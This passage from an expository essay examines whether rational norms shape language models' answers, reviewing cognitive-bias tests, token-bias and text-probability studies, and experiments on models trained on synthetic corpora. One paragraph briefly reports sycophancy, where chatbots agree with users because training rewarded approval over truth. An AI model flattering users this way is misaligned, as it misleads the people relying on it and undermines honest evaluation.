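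These scores measure how closely a model meets a norm, but not whether the norm is effective, because nobody knows how the models would have scored without the norm's influence.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measured how well pretrained models from five families adjust their credences when a prompt contains new evidence. The larger and more capable models followed Bayes' theorem more closely. None of the models had been fine-tuned, so on Hofweber and colleagues' view they are not subject to norms of rationality. The larger models may still have scored better because the conclusions in most text roughly fit the evidence, and larger models predict text better.

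Potash's problems come closer to testing effectiveness because they rule out the simplest kind of copying. No training text discusses the invented textile plant, and the model can't see its earlier answers. But when the prompt gives every number, a model that does each calculation correctly will be coherent even if nothing in it compares the answers. When the prompt says "usually", the model has to supply a number, and a fixed habit of treating "usually" as 80% would be enough to make its answers agree. Training might have produced that habit because it makes answers consistent, in which case the norm would have had some influence. But the habit might simply reflect how people use the word, and the score would be the same either way.

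Even an improvement in a coherence score can mislead. Paleka and colleagues wrote a program that takes a forecast from GPT-4o-mini, asks the model logically related questions, and adjusts the forecast to fit the answers better. When the program asked about the negation of the original question, the forecasts became more coherent on the negation check but did not reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate. Someone who looked only at the negation check might have concluded that a norm of coherence had gained influence over the forecasts, when the program had only enforced one consequence of that norm.

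## What reasoning tests written for people show about models

Many researchers have given language models the problems that psychologists wrote for people, instead of studying the models' credences. They can then compare the models' answers with fifty years of human ones. They mostly use the method that exposed anchoring, which is to change something that should make no difference and see whether the answer changes.

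Models suit this method better than people in one respect, because an experimenter can give both versions of a problem to the same model. A model normally keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Tversky and Kahneman needed two groups for their wheel of fortune experiment because someone who had seen a 10 could not answer afresh after seeing a 65.

### How a human test becomes a test for models

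*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tests for 30 biases in this way. Each test has a control prompt and a treatment prompt, which differ only in the part meant to cause the bias. In one test of anchoring, both prompts describe a marketing manager with a budget for promoting a new service on social media, and the model picks a percentage from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The treatment prompt adds the question, "Do you intend to allocate more than 87% for this purpose?"

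Because a model might respond oddly to any one story, Malberg and colleagues had GPT-4o invent 200 situations that managers face in different industries and fill the gaps in each pair of prompts with matching details. Making five versions of each test brought the total to 30,000. They checked 300 by hand and found three with flaws that could affect the logic.

The score is usually the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one. It is positive if the answer moved in the direction the bias predicts for people. On a scale from 1 to 7, a move from 4 to 6 scores 2/6, or 0.33. Because of the division, a one-point move scores 0.5 from 1 to 2 but only 0.14 from 6 to 7.

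The sign of the score is essential because a large unsigned score may reflect only erratic answers. When Malberg and colleagues kept the signs, a program that picked options at random averaged about 0, since its shifts in the two directions cancelled out. When they ignored the signs, the random program averaged 0.54 and the 20 language models averaged 0.36.

A question about spending more than 87% might come from somebody who knows the budget, whereas a number from the wheel of fortune is random. A sensible manager could therefore take the 87% as a hint, and so could a model that has learned how people talk to managers.

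### Human errors appear and then disappear

*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022) was one of the first studies to treat a language model as a psychological subject. Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, 12 short problems from the psychological literature. It answered six correctly, and its six errors were all ones that people commonly make. For example, it answered that a woman named Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

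Binz and Schulz did not conclude that GPT-3 reasons as people do. Many of the problems are famous, so they were probably in its training data, and small changes to them led to answers that hardly any person would give. In one problem, 15% of a city's cabs are blue and 85% are green, and people usually neglect these proportions when they judge the colour of a cab in an accident. GPT-3's answer reflected the proportions and was roughly right. But when Binz and Schulz asked for the probability that the cab was black, it answered 20%, although all the cabs in the problem are blue or green.

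*Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) used new wordings to make the answers harder to recall. Research assistants wrote 150 variants of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In one variant, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker. The tempting answer for the rice cooker's price is $160, but the correct answer is $80. Another 50 questions, such as where on their bodies whales have their gills, contained a false assumption.

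The last version of GPT-3 answered 10.5% of the 200 questions correctly, ChatGPT 79.5% and GPT-4 97%. GPT-3 gave the tempting answer to about 87% of the reflection questions. It had the knowledge to spot the false assumptions, since it passed every separate check of the facts involved. It did not use that knowledge, just as the subjects did not use the proportions of engineers and lawyers once they had read a sketch.

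The earliest models that Hagendorff and Fabi tested, such as GPT-1, lacked the necessary arithmetic and general knowledge, so about 81% of their answers were neither correct nor the tempting mistake that people tend to make. Human-like errors became more common as models improved, then nearly vanished in ChatGPT and GPT-4. A rise in such errors can be a sign of progress, because a model has to be able to subtract 40 from 200 before it can make the same mistake as people.

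Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) reported in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* that models often made errors that differ from human biases. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) describes such errors reported in earlier work, including correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer and wrong reasoning that led to the right one. A person who reasons correctly and then writes down a different answer has made a slip, which would be odd to explain as the result of a mental shortcut.

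### Broader tests

Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models for 30 biases and found each bias in at least some of the models. The average bias scores were 0.41 for framing (answering differently when the same facts are described differently), 0.39 for anchoring and 0.33 for loss aversion (giving losses more weight than equal gains). More capable models were not clearly less biased. A very small model had one of the lowest scores, but it failed to choose any option in a third of the tests, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a model is rational.

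The largest survey, *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025), covers 2.8 million answers from 45 models to questions about eight biases. The models' answers fitted the bias being tested in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases.

A model that does perfectly on one test can fail another completely. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) reports results for GPT-4 and three models of similar age. All four avoided the conjunction fallacy every time, but on a question about anchoring, two always gave the rational answer, one gave it 43% of the time, and one never did.

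### Anchoring in models that only predict text

Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, measured anchoring from the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers. He reused the question about African countries in the United Nations and added five less familiar ones, such as one about the percentage of Asian countries. Each prompt first mentioned a number, usually from a wheel or a game. He then computed the model's probability for every answer from 0% to 100% and averaged the answers, weighted by those probabilities. This detects an effect of the first number that might not show up in a single answer.

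Valencia-Clavijo tested six small models, the largest of which was Llama-2-7B. Excluding the famous question, the high number produced a higher average answer than the low number in 58 of 60 comparisons. For the questions that used Tversky and Kahneman's numbers, 10 and 65, the median shift was about 7 percentage points, compared with 20 in their experiment. He warns against reading much into this difference, because the human figure comes from many people answering one question.

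The famous question gave the most extreme result. Llama-2-7B's average answer was 0.1% after the number 10 and 63% after the number 65. On the other questions, the same model's shifts ranged from a 6-point fall to a 53-point rise, so its answer to the famous question doesn't reliably show how it responds to anchors in general.

These six models had been pretrained but not fine-tuned, so on Hofweber and colleagues' view their anchoring is not irrational. It may even make their predictions more accurate. After a question about whether a percentage is more or less than 65, the next number in a text is probably closer to 65 than it would otherwise be, partly because people tend to ask about plausible numbers and partly because the people who answer are anchored too. So a pattern that shows a person failing to ignore irrelevant evidence can also appear in a model that isn't required to ignore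 it.

### Newer models

*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the errors that earlier studies found on classic tests. On less familiar material, recent models still respond to details that should not matter.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) gave 30 of Malberg and colleagues' tests, five for each of six biases, to seven models, mostly from 2025, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Kraishan collected ten answers to each prompt and measured the average shift as a share of the scale. Anchoring shifted every model's answers in the human direction, by 0.16 on average, while framing shifted them in the opposite direction, by 0.34. Loss aversion, escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing project because of what one has already invested) and confirmation bias (favouring evidence for one's existing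 beliefs) also shifted all seven models' answers opposite to the human direction, though less reliably across the five tests for each.

A reversed bias breaks the same norm, because the answer still depends on an irrelevant detail. But it is hard to explain as copying from people, since people don't make that mistake. Kraishan suggests that developers may have trained models to avoid human biases and overcorrected. The reversal could also come from the tests or their scoring. Malberg and colleagues used tests from the same collection and found framing effects in the same direction as people's. All seven of Kraishan's models answered the same five framing tests, so a peculiarity of those tests, or of how the scoring assigns a direction to each one, could reverse the result for every model.

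The newest models differ greatly in how much bias they show. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested models that can run searches while working on a task. On one measure of confirmation bias, the effect was 42 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 34 for Qwen3-Next, and indistinguishable from zero for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Since Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both date from 2026, a general rise in ability would not account for the gap between them.

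### Recalled solutions and copied mistakes

Text about the Linda problem usually contains the problem, the answer most people give, and an explanation of why that answer is wrong. Without applying the conjunction rule, a model that learned from such text could choose the feminist bank teller by repeating the subjects' answer, or the bank teller by repeating the textbook's. The data-only baseline could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 100% correct, depending on which kind of sentence the prompt resembles.

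Models appear to copy human choices, at least when a prompt describes them. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and a Qwen model about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and added that people prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a lottery that paid 10 of either currency and a certain sum in one of them. They chose the certain sum more often when it was in the currency people were said to prefer.

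The models might have assumed that people had a good reason for their preference. So in a second experiment, the prompt said only that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, as anyone would if the two were worth the same. The models still leaned towards Tenits.

Labelling a choice as a bias doesn't stop a model from copying it either. Yechiam and Tarabeih gave models the abstracts of three papers on loss aversion and then offered them bets. The papers estimated that people weigh losses 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07 times as heavily as gains. The models' choices were more loss-averse when the paper reported a stronger effect, even though the papers call loss aversion a bias. However, the prompt told the models to use only the information provided. A person given that instruction and a paper about other people's bets might reasonably think she should bet as they did.

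Besides copying, the amount of money influenced the models' answers. In the first experiment with the currencies, their preference for the popular currency weakened as the certain sum fell from 10 to 8 to 5. This kind of evidence is more informative than a count of errors because it shows how the balance between two competing influences changes when one gets stronger.

A model's correct answer can still be evidence that a norm is effective in it, even if the model learned the solution from text. People also learn the conjunction rule from books, and the students who used the law of large numbers in a telephone survey had learned it in class. If a model has read about the Linda problem and gets only that problem right, it has memorised an answer, but if it also gets the symptoms problem given to doctors and the coloured die problem right, the rule has influenced its answers.

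### Changing Linda to Bob

To find out how far the learning extends, an experimenter can keep a problem's logic and change its surface. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, say that a model has token bias if changes to the words that leave the logic intact shift its answers in a predictable direction. They wrote pairs of problems and predicted which member of each pair would be harder:

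- In some prompts, a solved example came before the new problem. The example was either the Linda problem or the same problem about a man called Bob. If models rely on the famous name, Bob should make them worse.
- A well-known puzzle asks for the smallest number of races needed to find the three fastest of 25 horses, with at most five horses in each race. If models remember the solution, they should do worse when the horses become bunnies.
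- A conjunction problem about Taylor Swift mentioned a failed first show and a million tickets sold. Here the famous name should do harm, since it makes the longer statement sound likely, so models should do better when she becomes Lauren.

The statistical test ignores pairs in which a model got both versions right or both wrong. If the surface makes no difference, the remaining pairs should split about evenly. Suppose a model is given 200 pairs and solves only the original in 30 of them and only the altered version in 10. The test statistic is then (10 − 30)/√(10 + 30), or about −3.2, which would be very unlikely by chance.

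GPT-4 and a Claude model did significantly worse on the horse puzzle when Jiang and colleagues changed the animals and numbers. In one case, GPT-4 solved a new conjunction problem after seeing one about Linda but not after seeing one about Bob. Jiang and colleagues conclude that any improvement most models show on such tasks comes mainly from token bias rather than better reasoning.

The test shows that surface details matter, but it doesn't show that little else matters. In the invented example, suppose the model solves both versions in 150 of the other pairs. It then gets 90% of the original problems and 80% of the altered ones right. The difference is statistically significant, but the model still solves most of the altered problems. Readers need the accuracy on the altered problems, not just a small *p*-value, to judge how much of a model's success depends on familiar words.

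People would also fail some of these tests. In one, Jiang and colleagues replaced the second statement, which fitted the description of a person, with a statement that did not fit, and expected models to make fewer errors. The conjunction fallacy in people also depends on that fit, and they nearly always obeyed the rule when they were given no description of Linda. If a "genuine reasoner" is never affected by such changes, most of Tversky and Kahneman's subjects were not genuine reasoners either. The change from Linda to Bob is more informative, because there is little reason to think it would make the example less useful to a person who had never heard of Linda.

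Other surface changes give similar results. In *Meaningless is better* (2024), models reasoned better when meaningless labels replaced the words that induce a bias. The labels remove the temptation, as leaving out Linda's description does, so the improvement doesn't show that the rule has become more influential. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), researchers added an irrelevant variable to physics problems for a small Qwen model. In 12 of 35 sets of problems, at least one altered version cut the probability of the right answer by 39% or more. Some of this may be ordinary variation with wording, since the measure takes the largest drop among several versions.

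### Correct answers that make improbable text

In all these tests, it is uncertain what the training text contained. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, found a way to detect the text's influence without knowing its contents. They chose tasks in which a mechanical rule determines the answer, and varied how probable that answer is as English text. This probability has no bearing on which answer is correct, but text prediction depends almost entirely on it.

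One task was to decode a message by moving each letter a set number of places back in the alphabet. GPT-4 got it right 51% of the time when the decoded message was a probable sequence of words, and 13% of the time when it was improbable. GPT-4 also had to reverse lists of words, and it succeeded 97% of the time when the result was a probable sentence and 53% when it was not.

The mistakes can look like sensible English. In another task, GPT-4 had to swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it. One list of words made no sense before or after the correct swaps, but GPT-4 made it more like a sentence by changing "It few with it" to "It flew with a few". In a cipher task, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the correct message was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning."

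An example with invented numbers shows how such errors can arise. Suppose the coded letters favour the right message over a rival by 100 to 1, but the rival is 1,000 times as probable as a piece of English text. A system that multiplies the two ratios will favour the rival by 10 to 1. This method works well for reading a note with a few smudged words, but poorly for decoding a cipher in which every letter is clear.

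How common a task is also affects how well models do it. Shifting letters 13 places in the alphabet is over 100 times as common on the internet as shifting them 12, and GPT-4 did better with 13. It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the answer wrong when multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31 instead.

These results are direct evidence that the data-fitting demand still influences models after fine-tuning. McCoy and colleagues describe the effect as friction between what a system developed to do and what people now use it for, and compare it to the back pain humans get from walking upright on a spine that evolved for four legs. This fits the view that the training text causes errors and is not a standard by which they count as successes. For example, it would be odd to say that GPT-4 succeeded at something when it decoded a message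 about the apocalypse that was not there.

The same figures show that the probability of the text is not the only influence on the output. There are so many improbable sequences of words that a model following only the probabilities of English would almost never produce the correct one. GPT-4 still reversed 53% of the improbable lists correctly, so something in it was following the rule. This rule is for a task and is not a norm of rationality, but an experimenter could look for the influence of a norm in the same way, by checking how often a model conforms to it when conforming produces improbable text.

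In a follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. The model did much better than its predecessors, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable.

For most tasks, o1-preview did as well on rare versions as on common ones, but some of these tasks may have been too easy to reveal a difference. When McCoy and colleagues made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", the model sorted into alphabetical order better than into reverse order. It was almost perfect at forming acronyms from either the first or the second letters of words, but its hidden reasoning used far more tokens for the second letters, which suggests that version was harder. Psychologists similarly use response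 times to find differences in difficulty between questions that people always get right.

The model dates from September 2024, and later models may be less sensitive to probability. People may be somewhat sensitive to it too, since a sentence that makes sense is easier to hold in mind than a jumble of words. But a person who decodes one letter at a time on paper has little reason to do worse when the message is strange.

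### The same result in a person and in a model

The table lists what each result usually suggests about a person new to the problem, and what else could produce that result in a model.

| Result | What it suggests about a person | What else could explain it in a model |
|---|---|---|
| The typical human error | She relied on a shortcut | It reproduced an error that is common in its text |
| The right answer to a famous problem | She applied the norm | It recalled the published solution |
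| The right answer to a reworded problem | She applied the norm | It recognised the type of problem and recalled the method |
| A different answer after an irrelevant number | She did not set the number aside | Nearby numbers in text tend to be similar |
| An error that people do not make | She slipped or misunderstood | The right answer was improbable as text |

The third explanation is the least damaging, because much of what people mean by learning a norm is acquiring a method that works on new problems. The other explanations leave open whether the model is sensitive to the norm at all.

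A large number of answers can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Yechiam and Tarabeih ran 100 separate sessions for each version of their experiments and treated each session as a participant. But running 100 sessions with one model is closer to asking one person 100 times, with her memory wiped in between, than to asking 100 people. The results reveal a great deal about that model and prompt but very little about others. Kraishan made over 12,000 requests but treated each test as one observation, so his conclusions about each bias rest on five tests.

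People who avoid one reasoning error tend to avoid others, so a person's success on one problem is some evidence of success on others. That inference is risky for models. One of the four models in *Behavioral Economics of AI* always obeyed the conjunction rule but also always followed the anchor. Someone who tested it only on conjunction problems would have missed its susceptibility to anchoring.

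An experimenter can also explain the norm to a model and ask whether its answer was a mistake, as Tversky and Kahneman did with the doctors. But chatbots tend to agree with their users, which is called sycophancy. Some researchers trace this to training that rewards human approval over truth. A model's agreement that it made a mistake is therefore evidence only if it agrees more often when its answer was wrong than when it was right.

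## Training models from scratch on text whose consistency is known

To test whether a norm has influenced a model's answers, an experimenter needs to know how consistent the answers would be if they reflected only the training data. Nobody can compute this data-only baseline for a commercial model, but a researcher who writes the training text herself can. She decides how often the text contradicts itself, trains a small model only on that text, and checks whether the model is more consistent than the text.

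### The ideal test

Suppose the researcher invents several thousand bridges and has a program write questions and answers about their dates. Counting the answers gives the baseline for each bridge. To find out whether the norm of coherence brings a model's total for a claim and its negation closer to 1 than the text's, she could proceed in four steps:

1. Write several corpora (bodies of training text) that differ only in how much the answers contradict one another.
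2. Pretrain a model on each corpus and check that it has learned the frequencies.
3. Fine-tune each model for truth by rewarding correct answers about half of the bridges.
4. Measure the totals for the other half, and compare them with the totals of identical models fine-tuned for equally long on something else, such as brevity.

She needs to test the other half because a model that has learned the truth about a bridge will answer consistently about it anyway. The models fine-tuned for brevity show whether any further training would have had the same effect. The table gives the expected totals for three simple cases.

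| Total supported by the text | The model only copies | Half of the excess removed | All of the excess removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.0 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Several corpora are better than one because fine-tuning may have side effects. Suppose it also makes the models more likely to answer "yes", which adds 0.1 to every total. If the norm removes half of the excess, the four totals are 1.1, 1.15, 1.2 and 1.3. A researcher with only the corpus that supports 1.2 would measure 1.2 and conclude that nothing had changed. With all four, she would see that the models' totals rise by 0.2 from the first corpus to the last, while the text's totals rise by 0.4.

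A general loss of confidence could also look like the influence of a norm. If fine-tuning moved every credence halfway to 0.5, then 0.7 and 0.5 would become 0.6 and 0.5. Their sum would fall from 1.2 to 1.1, halving the excess over 1, even though the model had not compared the two answers. To detect this, the researcher can include some bridges about which the text is consistent. Credences of 0.9 and 0.1 are already coherent, so a pull towards coherence would not change them, but a loss of confidence would turn them into 0.7 and 0.3.

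Hofweber and colleagues also describe a simpler test, in which the model learns only from consistent text. Any inconsistency in its beliefs would be a failure of rationality, they say, although it might also mean that the model had learned the text badly. Consistent beliefs would not show the influence of a norm, because a model that only copied the text would be consistent too. Text that developers select for truth has the same drawback, because true statements never contradict one another. To separate the two demands, the researcher needs text that contradicts itself and a later stage of training for truth.

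### Why ordinary text cannot serve

Nobody controls the consistency of ordinary text, and checking it would be hard even if someone had already translated the text into simple claims joined by "and", "or" and "not". Deciding whether the resulting statements can all be true together is an NP-complete problem. A computer can quickly check a proposed list of which simple claims are true and which are false, but no known method always finds a list that works quickly, and 300 claims already allow about 10⁹⁰ lists. Programs do solve many large problems of this kind in practice, but translating the text would still be very hard, and mistakes in the translation would look like contradictions in the text.

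An invented language can avoid both difficulties. Suppose every sentence in it states that one person is taller than another. The sentences are consistent unless some of them form a circle, as in "Ann is taller than Bea", "Bea is taller than Cat" and "Cat is taller than Ann". A computer can find such circles quickly, even among millions of sentences.

### An invented world built from Wikidata

In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) trained a model on an artificial corpus. The study mainly examined model editing, which means changing a trained model so that it gives a new answer about a particular fact. Hofweber and colleagues, who all took part in the study, present it as a step towards the test they propose.

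The corpus describes a world based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each of 100,000 facts, such as where somebody studied, a program wrote ten short sentences. At least six gave the same answer, which counts as true in the invented world, and the rest could give a different one. The program also wrote sentences that labelled claims as true or false, including claims with "and", "or" and "not". Hase and colleagues used the resulting 204 million tokens to train a model with 83 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The model learned more than 90% of the facts.

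For comparison, they built a program that forms credences by Bayesian rules from the same text. Suppose three schools are possible and seven of the ten sentences about a woman name the same one. This Bayesian agent adds one to the count for each school, so its credence in the school named seven times is 8/13, or about 0.62. Some facts in the invented world depend on others. For example, a person's likely occupation depends on where they studied, so the agent calculates its credence in each occupation by averaging over the possible schools.

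Hase and colleagues then edited the model one fact at a time. They adjusted a small part of it in 40 steps until it completed a sentence with the new answer. The Bayesian agent received the same fact as evidence, usually strong enough to raise its credence in the fact to 0.95, and recalculated whatever depended on it. In one case, they changed Grace Stone Coates's place of study to San Salvador University, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The model learned the new university but kept the old occupation. It also still did not label the statement that she had studied at San Salvador University as true.

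Where an edit should have changed the answer about a dependent fact, the model's accuracy on that fact fell from 0.97 to 0.01. An answer counts as accurate if it agrees with the Bayesian agent, whose answer had changed, so a model that kept all its old answers would score close to zero. The drop therefore does not mean that the model forgot what it knew.

It is less clear what the failure shows about norms. Hase and colleagues give three possible reasons why an edit does not spread to related beliefs. The editing method may be at fault, the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or it may be modelling its pretraining text instead of trying to be consistent. Pretraining also gives a model no practice in revising beliefs, because the text does not change while the model learns. And the edit rewarded only one completion of one sentence.

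### Errors that the text may explain

The measurements taken before the editing are more relevant to the ideal test. Hase and colleagues checked four equations and averaged the difference between the two sides of each. In the table, P(*A*) is the probability that the model labels the claim *A* "true".

| Check | Equation | Error before editing | Error after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | The probability of completing the sentence with a given answer = P(the completed sentence) | 0.40 | 0.52 |
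| Negation | P(*A*) = 1 − P(not-*A*) | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| "And" | P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B*) | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| "Or" | P(*A* or *B*) = P(*A*) + P(*B*) − P(*A*) × P(*B*) | 0.21 | 0.21 |

These errors are large, given that probabilities range only from 0 to 1. Hase and colleagues conclude that the model violates basic axioms of probability and does not seem to have learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean. They add that a larger model might do better.

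The equations for "and" and "or" hold only if the two claims are independent. For credences of 0.6 and 0.5, the equation for "and" gives 0.3, but without independence anything from 0.1 to 0.5 would be coherent. Hase and colleagues picked the second claim at random, so independence is a reasonable assumption, but some of the measured error may still not be incoherence.

The negation check has a different problem, because the text itself fails it. The program that wrote the corpus allowed wrong labels on plain claims but labeled every claim containing "not" correctly, to make the word easier to learn. Suppose seven of the ten labels on a plain claim are "true" and the labels on its negation are always "false". A model that copied these labels perfectly would have credences of 0.7 and 0, which add up to 0.7 instead of 1, an error of 0.3. For claims that give the true answer, copying would produce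 errors from 0 to 0.4, depending on how many of the ten labels are wrong.

The model's average error of 0.22 falls inside that range, so the model may have failed to learn what "not" means, or it may have learned the labels rather well. Hase and colleagues could have computed the data-only baseline for each claim from the corpus they built, but they report the model's errors without it.

### Does tracking the text show that a norm is effective?

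Hofweber and colleagues summarize this work more optimistically, writing that the model's probabilities appear to track how incoherent the training data is, which "largely speaks in favor of rational norms being effective".

If a model only copies its training text, its totals should closely track the text's. When its total is 1.1 for text that supports 1.1, and 1.4 for text that supports 1.4, there is no sign that anything besides the text has influenced it. An effective norm would make the model's totals rise more slowly than the text's.

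The summary makes more sense as an answer to the worry that models might be even less coherent than their training text. If a model is exactly as incoherent as that text, its incoherence needs no further explanation, and on Hofweber and colleagues' approach there is no extra failure of rationality. That would be good news about the model, but it would not show that a norm had made its answers more coherent.

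The study also provides little evidence of tracking. Showing that one quantity tracks another requires varying the second, but the appendix to Hase and colleagues' paper describes a single corpus, made with one set of rules about how many sentences could be wrong. Although the number of wrong sentences differed from fact to fact, the tables of results average over the facts. The fit to the text was also loose. For subjects that an edit did not concern, the model's probabilities differed from the Bayesian agent's by about 0.24 on average.

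On Hofweber and colleagues' account, coherence norms did not apply to Hase and colleagues' model, because Hase and colleagues did not fine-tune it for truth and deliberately put false sentences into its corpus. Even if the model had been more coherent than its text, Hofweber and colleagues could not have counted this as a norm of rationality taking effect.

### Consistent authors and inconsistent majorities

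An earlier experiment came closer to the ideal test. Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, trained models on 120 corpora that differed in how much their imaginary authors disagreed, and computed how inconsistent each corpus was as a whole. They wanted to explain errors like this one: XLM-RoBERTa, an older language model, judged that Warsaw is north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw.

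Their artificial language has 200 names and two relations, which one can read as "taller than" and "shorter than". Each corpus contains about 100,000 texts by 5, 15 or 25 authors. Every author ranks some of the 200 people by height and writes only what follows from that ranking, so no author ever contradicts herself. Yet the authors can contradict themselves as a group. Suppose that three authors rank Ann, Bea and Cat from tallest to shortest in different orders:

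| Claim | Ann, Bea, Cat | Bea, Cat, Ann | Cat, Ann, Bea | Share who agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann is taller than Bea | Yes | No | Yes | 2/3 |
| Bea is taller than Cat | Yes | Yes | No | 2/3 |
| Cat is taller than Ann | No | Yes | Yes | 2/3 |

A majority accepts each of the three claims, but the claims cannot all be true. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. A model that matched the text would give each claim a probability of 2/3, and if it gave the more probable answer to each question, it would contradict itself.

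Betz and Richardson count a set of three such claims as a violation if the two lowest credences add up to more than 1. The credences of 2/3 are a violation on this measure, but they satisfy the probability axioms, since somebody who thought each of the three rankings equally likely to be right would have exactly these credences. The measure is therefore stricter than probabilism and closer to a test of outright belief, because a thinker who accepts whatever seems more likely than not would accept all three claims.

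The trained models mostly copied the group's opinions. On claims where more than two thirds of the authors had a view that they could express, the models' credences typically differed by 0.10 to 0.15 from the share of authors who agreed. Some models violated up to a fifth of the constraints. Models trained on more inconsistent corpora tended to have more violations, with a correlation of 0.54. Betz and Richardson attribute the models' inconsistency to this copying of group opinion. But that correlation accounts for only about 29% of the variation between models, so other things must matter too, such as how well each model learned claims that few authors mentioned.

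Hofweber and colleagues describe this kind of tracking, and here it is measured across corpora that actually differ. Betz and Richardson attribute it to the text and do not take it as a sign of rationality.

### Models that train on their own arguments

Betz and Richardson then tried to remove the inconsistency without giving the models new information. In each of 600 rounds, a program picked claims to which the model gave high probability and had the model continue them into longer texts. It kept the texts to which the model gave the highest probability, hid the word for "taller" or "shorter" in each sentence, and trained the model to fill the gaps. The program never checked whether the sentences were consistent or true.

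This self-training greatly reduced the rate of violations. Among models whose corpora came from 15 authors with very different rankings and limits on which claims they could express, the rate fell from roughly 15% to less than 4%. Control models that went through the same procedure with texts from the original corpus showed no comparable improvement, so the reduction depended on the source of the texts and not just on the additional training.

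A loss of confidence might explain part of the result. A model that gave every claim a credence of 0.5 would have no violations, because its two lowest credences would add up to exactly 1. The models' credences moved sharply towards 0.5 at the start of self-training. They then gradually became more extreme again, which suggests that the models had not simply become uncertain about every claim.

A more interesting explanation is that the imaginary authors argue rather than list their opinions at random. For example, they write that Ann is taller than Bea, that Bea is taller than Cat, and that Ann is therefore taller than Cat. A model that predicts such texts learns to follow two claims with their consequence. When it starts from its own strong beliefs, it writes what follows from them, and training on the result raises its credence in those consequences. Betz and Richardson report that a model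 sometimes wrote sentences that it disbelieved at the time, as one would expect if the argument so far had outweighed its earlier opinion.

If this is right, the models learned from the same text both the contradictions and how to remove them. The influence was counterfactual, since the contradictions stayed without the self-generated arguments. It also came from a habit of inference, which is closer to a norm of coherence than a preference for particular answers is. A further experiment could test the explanation by training models on text in which the authors express the same opinions in random order. Self-training should then help much less.

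On Hofweber and colleagues' account, however, coherence norms applied neither to these models nor to Hase's. Nobody trained them for truth, and their world has no agreed facts about who is taller, apart from some opinions that all the authors in a corpus share. The experiment shows that something can push a model towards coherence even if no norm requires the model to be coherent.

The 2022 measure was stricter than probabilism. Betz and Richardson (2023) tested the probability axioms more directly in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, where they trained models on 60 corpora in the same language. One of their checks multiplies a model's credence in one claim by its credence in a second claim given the first. Swapping the claims should leave the product unchanged, because either way it should equal the credence that both claims are true. For example, if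 a model has a credence of 0.5 that Ann is taller than Bea, and of 0.8 that Bea is taller than Cat given that Ann is taller than Bea, the product is 0.4, and it should still be 0.4 when the claims are swapped.

The pretrained models were not fully coherent, even though every text they were trained on was consistent. Self-training again made them more coherent, as measured by both the probability axioms and logical checks, such as whether "Ann is taller than Bea" and "Bea is shorter than Ann" get the same credence. Another logical check, whether the credences in "Ann is taller than Bea" and "Ann is shorter than Bea" add up to 1, is uninformative. These credences are the probabilities of two words for the same gap, so they add up to nearly 1 in any model that has learned which words can go there.

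Betz and Richardson also gave the self-trained models new evidence, a sentence that contradicted something all the authors had agreed on. Models that continued to train on their own texts gradually adjusted their other credences to fit it, roughly as Bayesian rules require. When the researchers turned self-training off, the models no longer kept their beliefs coherent in this way.

Hase and colleagues' edited model did not adjust its related beliefs at all. This is compatible with Betz and Richardson's result, since Hase and colleagues changed only one completion, whereas Betz and Richardson let their models write out the consequences and learn from them. Hase and colleagues also compared their model with an ideal agent, while Betz and Richardson compared each model's new credences with its own earlier ones. A model can meet Betz and Richardson's standard even if its earlier credences reflected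 the text poorly.

### Correct answers and consistent errors

A model can become more coherent without becoming more truthful. Krestnikov's experiment with correct and wrong answers to the same mathematical problems helps to separate the two. Its baseline is exactly 0.500, so a model that prefers correct answers gives them more than half of the probability.

That share is hard to measure. Researchers usually compare the probability of the correct answer with that of a single wrong answer. Suppose a problem has ten possible wrong answers, and a model gives 0.5 to the correct one and 0.05 to each of the others. The correct answer is more probable in every comparison, but the wrong answers together are as probable as the correct one. Making the errors more varied therefore raises the score without making the model more likely to answer correctly.

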